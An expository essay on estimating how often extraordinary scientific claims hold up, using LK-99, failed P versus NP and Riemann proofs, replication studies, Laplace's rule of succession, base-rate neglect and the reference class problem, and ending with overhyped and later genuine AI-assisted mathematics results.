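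Confirmation came even faster for magnesium diboride. In January 2001 Jun Akimitsu's group in Japan announced that this simple compound superconducts at 39 kelvin. Chemists had known of it since the 1950s, and suppliers already sold it. Researchers at Ames Laboratory in Iowa made their own samples and wrote up a confirmation before the end of the month, before Akimitsu's paper appeared in *Nature* on 1 March.

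These cases differ from LK-99 more clearly in how quickly they were confirmed than in the size of the claimed leap. Other groups reproduced each of the true results within months, sometimes weeks, using equipment that many laboratories already had. High-pressure claims are harder to judge this way because far fewer laboratories can check them. The size of the leap does not separate the true results from LK-99. The record rose fourfold between early 1986 and early 1987, while the LK-99 team claimed a threefold jump, from a record of about 135 kelvin at ordinary pressure to about 400.

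These successes don't provide a success rate, because people remember them for having succeeded, and nobody has listed all the surprising claims at lower temperatures. Some of those claims failed, such as a report of superconductivity at about 120 kelvin in a tungsten oxide, which the 2019 review describes as never confirmed. None of the several dozen claims of superconductivity at room temperature and ordinary pressure has held up. A larger share of the surprising but less ambitious claims has held up, though the exact share is unknown.

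### Famous mathematical problems

Mathematics has a better list of failed claims. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer could quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. It is still open, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a correct solution. The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger collected attempted solutions on *The P-versus-NP page*. The page had 43 entries in November 2008, when the security researcher Bruce Schneier mentioned it in *P = NP?* and advised readers to ignore all such papers (Schneier, 2008). By its last revision, in September 2016, it had 116, an increase of about nine a year.

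Kenneth Regan sorted the entries on Woeginger's page for *Our Thoughts on P=NP* (Lipton, 2020) and found 62 attempts to prove that P equals NP and 49 attempts to prove that it doesn't. The rest were three arguments that nobody can settle the question, one entry with no claim, and one that claimed both answers. At least 49 of the proofs must therefore be wrong, whichever answer is right. Woeginger noted that experts had accepted only one paper on the page as correct, in which Mihalis Yannakakis showed that one attempted method could never work.

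The figure of 116 is inexact. One entry describes an unfinished proof, and another offers only "evidence" in a restricted model of computation. Several people have more than one entry, and one entry covers four proofs by Moustapha Diaby. For many entries the page lists no specific error, so "failed" often means only that specialists did not accept the proof. Some of the papers appeared in journals, and a conference gave one of Diaby's a certificate of merit.

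The list also leaves out most attempts. *P v NP Papers Galore* (2025), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that he receives about one a month, and that seven arrived in the two weeks before he wrote it. At one a month, he would receive more in ten years than Woeginger listed in total. A commenter under the post announced a machine-checked proof, which is written in a formal language so that a program can verify every step. Another reader opened the file and found that the theorem called "P_not_equal_NP" contained only the word "True". The program had verified that, and not any statement about P or NP.

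The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Watkins's *proposed (dis)proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis* is an unnumbered list of attempts to settle it, the newest from 2018. One author called his proof so simple that he suspected an error he couldn't find. In another entry, news media credited Opeyemi Enoch with a proof in November 2015, although the abstract of the conference talk did not claim one. A count of dramatic claims can therefore include some that journalists created.

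Eminent mathematicians have failed too. Michael Atiyah, who had won the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, presented a short proof of the Riemann hypothesis at a meeting in Heidelberg in September 2018. AMS's *On Michael Atiyah and the Riemann Hypothesis* (2018) recorded early doubts, and specialists never accepted the argument. Cook mentions in *Riemann hypothesis, the fine structure constant, and the Todd function* that readers sent in many other simple proofs within a few days. No proof held up until November 2026, when a machine-checked proof found with AI settled the question.

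Mathematicians have sometimes proved a theorem after a long run of failed attempts. A prize for proving Fermat's Last Theorem drew 621 attempts in its first year, 1907–08, and thousands more followed. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, a reviewer found a serious gap, and Wiles repaired it with Richard Taylor's help the next year. Other mathematicians took about three years to check Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which he posted online in 2002 and 2003. Well under one in a thousand claimed proofs of Fermat's theorem succeeded. But Wiles, unlike most of the others who tried, was a leading number theorist building on recent results.

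Ordinary published mathematics is far more reliable, but it also contains mistakes. Bernstein's *Proof errors* quotes a tally by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport of 51 papers reviewed by the mathematician George Bergman, who found an incorrect statement in exactly a third of them. Many such errors can be repaired, and the tally covers only the papers that one careful reviewer happened to receive.

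### Medical discoveries

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) examined 101 articles, found by searching six leading journals from 1979 to 1983, that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. The study checked what had become of each by October 2002. Because it started with the original articles, its count didn't depend on which claims people remembered.

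Of the 101 technologies, 27 had been tested in at least one published randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. For 19 of those, at least one trial was favourable. Five were in licensed clinical use, and only one was widely used.

Some of the 96 or 100 discoveries that didn't fulfil their promise may still have been correct about cells or animals but too toxic, too expensive or no better than existing treatments. Nobody had published a randomised trial for 74 of them. Industry involvement was the strongest predictor of testing in people, which happened about eight times faster when an author worked for a company. Companies may have chosen the better ideas, or their money may have sped up the testing. The study measures how often promises came true within about twenty years. That is the right measure for someone buying shares or hoping for a cure, but it is too pessimistic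 for judging whether the biology was right.

In 2012 Glenn Begley and Lee Ellis published a count that came closer to measuring how often claims are true. Scientists at the drug company Amgen had tried to confirm the findings of 53 "landmark" cancer papers and had succeeded with six. But Begley and Ellis did not name the papers, so nobody outside Amgen could check the selection or the experiments.

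Claims that have already reached patients hold up more often. Ioannidis (2005) compared clinical studies from 1990 to 2003 that had more than 1,000 citations each with later research. Of 45 studies that had found a treatment effective, later work supported 20, contradicted seven and found weaker effects for another seven. The remaining 11 had gone largely untested. These studies came at the end of a long process that had already removed most bad ideas. Selecting highly cited studies might also favour results that survived long enough to collect citations.

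### Ordinary published results

Most published findings are much less dramatic than a new superconductor, so their replication rate gives a rough idea of how often ordinary science goes wrong. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., *Nature*, April 2026) reports the largest recent project, in which teams tried to replicate 274 positive findings from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original for 151 findings, or 55%. If each paper counts equally, the rate is 49%.

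The teams chose papers at random but could only replicate what was practical. They started work on 198 of 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164. Studies that need rare data or expensive equipment are probably underrepresented, and nobody knows whether they would replicate more or less often.

The success rate also depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from pooling the original result with the replication, which counts the original result as evidence for its own claim. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) reanalysed the data and argued that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm verdict. Methods that combined the two and corrected for bias in the original gave evidence of a real effect in 59% to 81% of the pairs. Many of the "failed"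 findings may therefore be real but smaller than first reported.

*A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates* (Villaseñor and Nax, 2026) compared 31 replication projects, mostly in psychology and the social sciences, and found no overall trend in replication rates over time. It also found hints that replication projects tend to report extreme rates, which would be the same bias the projects set out to expose.

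An easier test is whether other people can get the published numbers from the original data. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report that teams fully reproduced 58% of recent articles in a leading psychology journal when they started from the final dataset, but only 28% when they started from the raw data. A finding that passes this test may still be false, since the original experiment may have been flawed.

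Surprising findings are probably less likely than average to be true. In a 2015 project that repeated 100 psychology studies, 36% of the replications gave significant results, and the more surprising the original finding, the less likely it was to replicate. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) shows why with a calculation. Suppose researchers test 110 ideas, of which 10 are right, in trials so small that they detect only a fifth of real effects. That gives two true positives. At the usual statistical threshold, 5% of the 100 wrong ideas also look successful, which gives five false positives, so only two of the seven positive results are true. The smaller the share of tested ideas that are right, the smaller the share of positive results that are true, even if every researcher is honest and careful.

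### Why the counts are uncertain

Dramatic claims turn out to be true less often than people remember, because many failures are forgotten. A claim that collapses within a week may leave only a deleted post, and a proof sent by email leaves no public record. Woeginger's list of claimed P versus NP proofs stopped in 2016, so it omits later attempts.

People can also make the opposite error and underestimate how often dramatic claims are true, because confirmed surprises soon stop looking surprising. Few people now think of magnesium diboride as a dramatic claim, since it is a known superconductor. Chu's term "USO" reinforces this bias because a report leaves the category as soon as somebody confirms it. Anyone who lists extraordinary claims from memory is likely to include notorious failures and a few revolutions but miss the more modest successes.

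Most entries on Woeginger's list attracted almost no public attention, while LK-99 attracted an enormous amount, and it isn't clear which way this biases a comparison. Popular claims may be less likely than average to be true, because excitement helps a claim spread whether or not the evidence is good. They may also be more likely to be true, because specialists dismiss the most hopeless claims before anyone else hears of them. To find out, someone would have to record claims as they appear, before knowing which will spread or succeed, as Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues did by starting from old journals. Nobody seems to have done this for physics.

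Even when a claim is true, the effect often turns out to be smaller than first reported, which makes it harder to say whether the claim "held up". Statisticians call the reason the winner's curse, after auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Suppose a treatment has a true effect of 1 unit, and random error typically puts each study's estimate off by about 1 unit in either direction (a standard deviation of 1). If journals publish only results above 2, about 16% of the studies are published, and the average effect they report is about 2.5. All of the published studies exaggerate, although the effect is real and nobody cheated. An exact repeat of any of them would have only a 16% chance of passing the same threshold, so it would usually look like a failed replication.

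Results like this are common. The median effect, measured as a correlation on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the 2026 replications. Tyner and colleagues expected some decline because they had replicated only positive results. The size of the decline isn't enough to determine how much of it came from selecting positive results rather than from bad methods or real differences between the studies.

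The "osteoporosis gene" is an extreme case. In 1994 *Nature* announced on its cover that variants of one gene could explain 75% of the inherited variation in bone density. Ioannidis describes what followed. Three years later the team corrected a laboratory error and still found an association, though a weaker one. More than 100 mostly small studies tried to replicate it, and one analysis combining earlier studies put the odds against chance at about a million billion to one. Then a collaboration with roughly 100 times as many participants as the original study found that the gene explained less than 1% of the variation. In 2000, a count of confirmed claims could well have included this one.

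### From a count to a probability

If none of 48 similar claims was true, a reader should still give the next one a small probability above zero. Under Bayes' rule, a probability of zero stays at zero however strong the evidence, so nothing could ever change the reader's mind. Laplace found a simple way to calculate this small probability in the eighteenth century.

Laplace's rule of succession starts from complete ignorance of the underlying success rate, treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n tries, the probability that the next try succeeds is

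(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no successes in 48 tries, the estimated chance of success is 1/50, or 2%. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

The chance of a success after n failures in a row comes from averaging over every possible success rate p from 0 to 1, weighted equally. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which averages 1/(n + 1). The chance of n failures followed by a success is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which averages 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Dividing the second average by the first gives 1/(n + 2), which is 1/50 after 48 failures.

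A run of 48 failures is consistent with a range of success rates. If 2% of such claims were true, it would still happen about 38% of the time. If 6% were true, it would happen only about 5% of the time, so a success rate much higher than 6% is hard to believe.

The table applies the rule to the counts above. For room-temperature superconductors, 48 is only one reading of "dozens".

| What happened to the claims | Successes | Claims | Observed share | Laplace's rule |
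|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room-temperature superconductor confirmed | 0 | 48 (illustrative) | 0% | 2.0% |
| P versus NP solution accepted | 0 | 116 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Promising discovery in wide medical use | 1 | 101 | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Promising discovery licensed for medical use | 5 | 101 | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| Landmark cancer paper confirmed by Amgen | 6 | 53 | 11.3% | 12.7% |
| Highly cited treatment supported by later studies | 20 | 45 | 44.4% | 44.7% |
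| Social or behavioural finding replicated | 151 | 274 | 55.1% | 55.1% |

Laplace's rule matters most when there are few or no successes, but that is also when its assumptions most affect the result. With no record at all, it gives the first claim a 50% chance, which is very high for an extraordinary claim. Under another standard starting assumption, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, the probability after 48 failures is about 1% instead of 2%. Mistakes in the count have a similar effect. Another 48 forgotten failures would lower Laplace's figure to 1/98, while two overlooked successes would raise it to 3/52, or nearly 6%. The superconductor record therefore supports an estimate of about one or two per cent, and perhaps several times more or less.

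The rule also treats the claims as separate draws from the same pool, which poorly describes the P versus NP list. If P does not equal NP, that one fact guaranteed that all 62 attempts to prove they are equal would fail, so those failures are weak evidence about the chances of a careful proof that they are not. Laplace knew that a count can leave out the most important information. He used the rule and 5,000 years of recorded sunrises to calculate odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day, but added that anyone who understood why it rises should be far more confident.

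## How should a record of failure be weighed against new evidence?

A reader who starts from a prior of about 2% for a new room-temperature superconductor has to decide how far a video, a calculation or a failed replication should move that estimate. Philosophers and mathematicians worked out most of the answer in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, while arguing about miracles.

### From miracles to likelihood ratios

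In 1740 the English clergyman Arthur Ashley Sykes conceded that reports of miracles needed "extraordinary proof", according to Deming, but thought that fulfilled prophecies supplied it. Hume turned this idea into a comparison in *Of Miracles*. If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask which was less likely, that it had happened or that the witness was lying or mistaken. He held that testimony could establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event. He added that people enjoy wonder and like passing it on, so false stories of miracles are common and hearing one is weak evidence that a miracle occurred.

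Hume weighed evidence by subtracting the smaller number of observations from the larger. Deming applies this literally. If people have seen lead fall a million times, it would take a million and one observations to establish that a piece of lead can hang in the air. But this method treats every observation as equally informative. Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, considered a report that a hundred thrown dice had all landed on the same face. Nobody should believe one man who said so, but people who had seen it themselves, checked the circumstances carefully and compared notes with other witnesses should accept it, however improbable it was.

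Laplace also showed how to do the calculation. An urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten says someone drew the white ball. In 10,000 draws, the white ball comes up about 10 times, and the witness reports it correctly 9 times. A black ball comes up 9,990 times, and the witness falsely says "white" on 999 of them. Only 9 of the 1,008 reports of a white ball are true, which is less than 1%. With a million balls in the urn, the share of true reports falls to about 1 in 111,000.

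Now suppose the urn holds a thousand numbered balls, and the same witness reports number 79. That draw also has a one-in-a-thousand chance, yet Laplace gave the report a 90% chance of being true. A lying witness has 999 wrong numbers to choose from and would rarely pick 79, whereas the only possible lie about a black ball is "white". The likelihood ratio is therefore 9 for the white ball and almost 9,000 for the number. If the witness had a reason to name 79 and did so in one of every nine lies, the probability would drop from 90% to 7.5%. So the strength of a report depends on both the witness's general honesty and how easily the report could have arisen if it were false.

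The modern slogan came much later, in a 1975 letter where Marcello Truzzi wrote that "an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof". Carl Sagan made his own version famous in 1979. According to Skepticblog's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012), the popular wording uses "demand", but Sagan preferred "require".

In terms of odds, the principle means that a claim becomes more likely than not only if the combined likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against it, so a claim at 49 to 1 against needs a ratio above 49. A ratio that large has to come mainly from evidence that would be improbable if the claim were false. Suppose an observation has a 50% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The ratio is then 5. Raising the first chance to 100% would only double the ratio, but lowering the second to 0.1% would raise it to 500. A theory that fits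 the data perfectly is therefore weak support for an extraordinary claim if another explanation, such as a loose wire, would also fit the data.

### Objections to the principle

Deming's main objection is that the word "extraordinary" is vague, which makes it easy to dismiss unwelcome work. In 2007 a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid impact had caused a sudden cooling about 12,900 years ago. Critics called this an extraordinary claim and warned that taking "spectacular stories" seriously would use up science's credibility. Deming thought the physical evidence, including glass spherules and iridium-rich sediment, was significant. Calling the claim extraordinary doesn't explain the spherules, whether or not the impact happened.

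Stating the principle as a likelihood ratio answers part of this objection. The same rule then applies to every claim, and "extraordinary" just means that the prior is low. People can still disagree about the prior, but they have to give a number that others can challenge.

The rule also gives no reason to ignore weak evidence. Ten independent observations, each with a ratio of only 2, multiply the odds by 1,024 and would raise a claim from 2% to 95%. A sceptic who dismisses each one because it isn't extraordinary will still be at 2%. This misuses the principle, and Deming is right to complain about it.

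Hume thought that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost "reasoned justly", because frost was so unlike anything the prince had experienced. The prince's initial doubt was reasonable even though the reports were true. It would have become unreasonable only if no number of independent travellers could have changed his mind.

### Do people ignore base rates?

Laplace criticised writers who held that a witness deserves the same trust whether the event is ordinary or extraordinary. Psychologists now call this mistake base-rate neglect, giving the prior too little weight when considering new evidence. Miller and Gelman (2018) argue that Laplace anticipated many ideas that psychologists developed in the 1970s.

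The best-known demonstration is the taxi problem, which *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) adapted from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In a city, 85% of the taxis are blue and 15% are green. A taxi hits someone at night and drives off, and a witness says it was green. Tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 such taxis, the witness would call 12 of the 15 green ones and 17 of the 85 blue ones green. The chance that the taxi was green is therefore 12 in 29, or 41%. Participants' median answer was 80%, the witness's accuracy, and only about one in ten came even roughly close to 41%.

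Bar-Hillel gave about 1,500 people, mostly applicants to the Hebrew University, some 45 problems of this sort. Most participants seemed to ignore the base rate because they thought it was irrelevant. The witness had seen this particular taxi, while the percentages described taxis in general. In another version with the same numbers, one of two pump motors had caused 85% of past breakdowns, and an imperfect test pointed to the other one. The median answer was 40%, almost exactly right. A history of breakdowns seems to be evidence about the motor itself. But such stories did not always get people to use the base rate properly, and across five of them the median answer ranged from 38% to 75%.

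LK-99 had the features that misled Bar-Hillel's participants. The levitation video showed one particular chip, whereas the earlier failed claims concerned other materials and laboratories. If the motor result applies here, readers might give the record more weight if they know that those claims failed for reasons such as impure samples and bad electrical contacts, though nobody seems to have tested this.

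People also combine pieces of evidence badly. When Bar-Hillel added a second witness, 70% accurate, who agreed that the taxi was green, 24 of 29 participants put the probability at 75%, the average of that figure and the first witness's 80%. But a second report that the taxi was green should strengthen the first. Together, the two reports justify a probability of 90% if the base rate is ignored and 62% if it is included.

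In one problem from Kahneman and Tversky's original experiment, published in 1973, participants read about a man called Jack who enjoys carpentry and mathematical puzzles. Some were told that he came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and others that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The mix made almost no difference to their estimates of the chance that Jack was an engineer.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) repeated the experiment with more than 2,000 people and found a milder result. The average answer was 52% with 30 engineers and 68% with 70, so participants used the base rate, but not enough. Someone who says 52% in the first case should say about 86% in the second, because the odds of picking an engineer are more than five times as high.

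Researchers have long disputed how general base-rate neglect is. Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that people almost always use base rates, though how much depends on the task. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), a reply, describes Koehler's critique as persuasive but possibly overstated. Gigerenzer (1991) had gone further, arguing that most of the supposed errors do not violate probability theory. In 1995 Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage restated such problems as counts of cases instead of percentages, and participants reached the exact answer about half the time. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* reviews experiments in which the neglect was also considerably smaller when people watched or carried out the random draw themselves.

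Professional experience doesn't fully prevent base-rate neglect. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found varying degrees of it in many surgeons' answers to clinical scenarios. In one of its examples, a patient has a 5% chance of a broken wrist bone. A positive scan raises this only to about 15%, because the scan is also positive for a quarter of patients without a fracture.

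People tend to take base rates into account but give them too little weight, especially when the base rate is a bare percentage and the new evidence is about a specific case. Readers of an online claim are usually worse off than people given the taxi problem, because nobody tells them the base rate.

Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, points out that people can neglect another base rate, how common the evidence is. A common sign looks more predictive than a rare one, even if both are right equally often. People may also confuse the share of superconductors that show a sign with the share of materials showing that sign that are superconductors. To judge Sinéad Griffin's calculation, for example, a reader needs to know how many ordinary materials also have flat bands.

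### LK-99 in numbers

The figures below are illustrative, and figures chosen after the event are easily made too neat. The prior of 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, comes from the record of earlier claims. Suppose a team with a real superconductor was twice as likely to produce the levitation video as a team without one, and a calculation like Griffin's was one and a half times as likely for a real superconductor as for another material. Suppose also that a competent laboratory following the vague recipe would have failed a third of the time if LK-99 worked, and practically always if it didn't.

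| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of earlier claims | – | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Levitation video | 2 | 2 to 49 | 4% |
| Favourable calculation | 1.5 | 3 to 49 | 6% |
| Failed replication | 1/3 | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Another failed replication | 1/3 | 1 to 147 | 0.7% |

All the favourable evidence together raises the probability to about 6%, and one failed replication cancels out that increase. The table treats the two failures as independent, which gives the second too much weight if both had the same cause.

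Fans of LK-99 could reasonably dispute the ratio for the failed replications. If the recipe was so poor that nine laboratories in ten would have failed even with a real superconductor, each failure has a ratio of only 0.9, and two failures would lower the probability from 6% to about 5%. This was probably the best argument for patience at the beginning of August 2023, but it was a reason to keep the probability near 6%, not to raise it.

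Someone who gave LK-99 a 40% chance before the failures had odds of 2 to 3. Reaching those odds from a prior of 1 to 49, or 2%, takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 33, but the video and the calculation had a combined ratio of 3. To justify 40%, the believer needed either evidence eleven times as strong or a prior of about 18%. A single independent success, from a laboratory that had announced its attempt in advance, might have had a ratio of about 17. That would have raised the probability from the 6% supported by the video and the calculation to about 50%, so waiting for such a result made much more sense than arguing about the video.

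People who neglect base rates can reach a belief of 40% from the same evidence. Shavit notes that researchers almost always describe this neglect with a single number that reduces the weight of the prior. A weight of one half means taking the square root of the prior odds before multiplying by the likelihood ratio. Answers to the engineer problem in *Twin-2K-500* suggest a weight of about 0.4, so one half is not extreme.

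*The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* studies what happens when people make this mistake each time new evidence arrives. Suppose a reader starts at odds of 1 to 49 and gives the prior half its proper weight at every step, which means taking the square root of the prior odds. The square root of 1/49 is 1/7, so the video takes this reader to odds of 2 to 7, or 22%, and the calculation then takes them to 45%. After both failed replications they are still at 15%, more than twenty times the correct figure. This reader believes the record and judges each piece of evidence correctly, but gives the record too little weight whenever new evidence arrives. Real readers may not behave this way, but the example shows that someone can reach a belief near 40% without badly misjudging the video.

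### Yudkowsky's questions

In *My current LK99 questions*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes attempting an explicit calculation like this one. Until then, he had bet on LK-99 using non-technical priors and the mood of the market. He gave up because he was too unsure of several important numbers for the calculation to seem worth doing. He considered the attempt a success because it showed him what he needed to find out.

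Yudkowsky also declined to name a prior. He thought that many people wrongly think a starting number is the essence of Bayesian reasoning, and that choosing one wouldn't help at that point. He wanted consistency from probability theory. He asked for a list of every supposedly surprising observation, with the best explanation an honest believer and an honest doubter could each give for it. Readers could then check each story for parts that were improbable in themselves or contradicted one another. They should also ask how likely each explanation would have sounded before anyone saw the data.

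The most important item in Yudkowsky's *My current LK99 questions* was a graph in which the voltage stayed near zero and then jumped. Danielle Fong had said the graph could only mean superconductivity or fraud. Yudkowsky asked whether experts agreed, or whether an honest mistake could have produced it.

A commenter with a doctorate in experimental condensed-matter physics replied that electrical leads "can explain almost arbitrary phenomena". If the contacts used to measure voltage block small currents, the reading can dip even though the material has ordinary resistance. Another experimental physicist wrote that a jump in such a graph does not imply superconductivity, because a large current heats the sample and can suddenly change the resistance of the contacts. This second physicist also noticed that the resistance curve reached zero in the team's April paper, but that a later preprint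 seemed to show the same data shifted upwards so that the curve stayed above zero.

An amateur with experience of electrical measurements disagreed. A loose contact might explain one curve, but the papers had several, and the current at which the jump occurred changed with temperature much as it would in a superconductor. The commenter said an error that did all this would have to be "remarkably precisely targeted", and asked the doubters to draw the faulty circuit. This was a fair challenge, and nobody in the thread fully met it. A materials chemist came close to the eventual answer by suggesting that about 1% of the sample was some other substance with strange properties. The Houston group later traced the jumps to copper sulfide, an impurity that the current had heated.

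Yudkowsky listed several ways a doubter could explain Griffin's calculation. The Korean team might have selected materials likely to have flat bands, such results might be common, or odd materials might tend to produce them. The first physicist thought "flat band" was an exaggeration here and that false positives were likely. A specialist in simulations said a room-temperature superconductor probably should give this result, but so do many materials that superconduct only at around 20 kelvin, and some that never superconduct. The specialist called the calculation evidence in favour, "but very weak", which fits a ratio of 1.5 much better than 10.

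The first physicist also showed how evidence can favour two hypotheses at once. Strong diamagnetism in the video was evidence for a superconductor, but even better evidence for an ordinary material that happened to be strongly diamagnetic. After rereading the magnetic data, the physicist added that one measurement looked nearly impossible without superconductivity, though a calibration error might explain it. The Houston group's later criticism of that data also suggests an error.

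Yudkowsky's method worked as intended. Within one thread, people who knew the field had described several honest mistakes that Fong's choice between fraud and discovery left out. But the method works less well when nobody has thought of the true explanation. Any specific fault, such as a heated grain of copper sulfide, sounds improbable beforehand, and even a long list of faults will be incomplete. A record of past failures avoids this problem because it includes every mistake that ever fooled a laboratory, even those that seemed impossible at the time. That is a strong reason to start from a prior after all, if people can agree on which record to use.

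### Which past claims count as similar?

LK-99 belongs to many groups of past claims, and their success rates differ enormously, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that this problem affects all the main theories of what probability is, including those that treat it as a personal degree of belief. In his view, it makes little sense to ask for the probability of an event without saying what it is conditional on.

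The table below applies the same illustrative evidence to three possible reference classes. The 20% is a guess, since nobody has counted those claims.

| Reference class | Prior | After video and calculation | After two failed replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room-temperature superconductors | 2% | 6% | 0.7% |
| Surprising superconductors at any temperature | 20% | 43% | 8% |
| Published social and behavioural findings | 55% | 79% | 29% |

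A believer who gave LK-99 a 40% chance and a sceptic who gave it 6% could therefore agree about the video, the calculation and Bayes' rule. The believer would only have to group LK-99 with the copper oxides of 1986 rather than with the many failed claims of room-temperature superconductivity.

Forecasters call reliance on the record of similar cases the "outside view". Kahneman illustrated it with a team he put together in the 1970s to write a school textbook. The members first took the "inside view", forecasting from the details of their own project, and expected to finish in about two years. One of them then recalled that around 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The book took eight years to finish.

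Critics say that the outside view is much less useful when the right comparison is in doubt. In a 2010 essay, Yudkowsky argued that it works well for tasks that closely resemble earlier ones, but that people also use it to end arguments, by picking a reference class that gives the answer they want and then refusing to discuss the details. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo proposed on LessWrong that people stop using the term, because it had come to cover many methods besides counting similar cases, including trust in experts and loose analogies. These are good objections to choosing a class carelessly, but they don't justify having no class, because someone who reasons only from the details still assumes some rate at which persuasive details turn out to be wrong.

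The argument for using the narrowest possible class of past cases is weak. Deming says that earlier failures of cold fusion count against a new attempt only if the apparatus and circumstances were identical. If even one setting has changed, the new experiment stands at "one-to-zero" in favour. By that standard, a record of failure could never count against a new claim. LK-99 would have stood at one to zero in July 2023, and so would each of the failed superconductors before it, because each was a new material.

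Deming also gives a better example. Millions of falling stones are no argument against aeroplanes, because aeroplanes have wings and engines, which remove the reason that stones fall. For a scientific claim, the test is likewise whether something new about it removes the cause of past failures. Earlier claims of room-temperature superconductivity mostly failed because of faulty or misread measurements, and LK-99 was an impure powder that few people had measured. Its chemical formula was new, but nothing about the formula made such errors less likely.

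The comparison with 1986 fails a similar test, even if we ignore how LK-99 turned out. One of the physicists who replied to Yudkowsky pointed out that Georg Bednorz and K. Alex Müller had made more cautious claims on clearer evidence than the LK-99 papers did. Readers in July 2023 could check this for themselves, so they had good reason to put the two claims in different classes. Psychology findings are a poor comparison because most of them were never improbable.

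A class also has to be large enough to be informative. If a reader narrows it to superconductors announced by a small private company with a video, there may be two earlier cases or none. After two failures, Laplace's rule gives the next claim a 25% chance, but that number comes almost entirely from the rule's starting assumption. Bar-Hillel discusses the same trade-off for taxis. If the share of blue taxis in the district where the accident happened is known, it should replace the city-wide share. But if the local figure is only an estimate, the city-wide figure still matters.

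It usually works better to base the prior on a fairly broad class of past claims and treat unusual features of the new claim as evidence. Each feature should count only once. Nearly every failed superconductor claim came with a graph of falling resistance, so a prior based on those failures already accounts for such a graph, and only an unusually good one should raise the probability that the new claim is true. Few earlier claims had a levitation video, so the worked example counts the video separately. A reader who based the prior on "claims with levitation videos" could not count the video again.

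Sometimes no single reference class is clearly best. *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996), a reply to Koehler, distinguishes between allowing people to adopt a base rate as their probability and requiring them to do so. It also allows for probabilities without exact values. A reader in July 2023 could have used a range of priors, such as 0.5% to 10%. The video and the calculation would have raised that range to between 1.5% and 25%, and the two failed replications would then have lowered the top of it to below 4%.

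## When was disbelief the mistake?

A base rate describes past claims, so it can go out of date. In October 2025, people who doubted that an AI model had solved ten open mathematical problems were right. Thirteen months later, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, and it was a mistake to dismiss that proof because so many earlier attempts had failed.

### Ten problems that already had solutions

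The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In mid-October 2025, OpenAI researcher Sebastien Bubeck wrote on X that the company's GPT-5 Pro model was "superhuman at literature search". He joked that it had "solved" problem 339 by finding that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier.

eWeek's *GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) traces how the claim grew. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On Bloom's site, "open" means only that Bloom hasn't seen a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers, unknown to Bloom, that already solved the problems.

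Each post differed only a little from the one before. Most readers would take "previously unsolved", which was false, to mean the same thing as "listed as open", which was true. The word "found" added to the confusion because it can mean either locating a solution in a library or working one out. The Decoder points out that Bubeck also used the phrase "found solutions", despite knowing what the model had done. So this exaggeration came from the company rather than from strangers on a forum.

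Marcus reports in *Erdosgate* that 100,000 people viewed Bubeck's version and that mathematicians and AI researchers objected within hours. He thought some of the people who had accepted it believed what they wanted to believe. Bubeck deleted the post and later explained that the excitement was about helping researchers find and connect existing knowledge. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, also saw literature searches, rather than the hardest open problems, as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. That view was sensible in October 2025 but soon needed revising.

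### How the record changed

By January 2026, people working with AI had proved Erdős problems that really had been open, according to a timeline from the organisation behind Lean, a language for writing machine-checked proofs. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes how two mathematicians solved another problem, which had a $1,000 prize, and had ChatGPT write the Lean proof. He remarks that "an AI said so" is not mathematics without the verifier.

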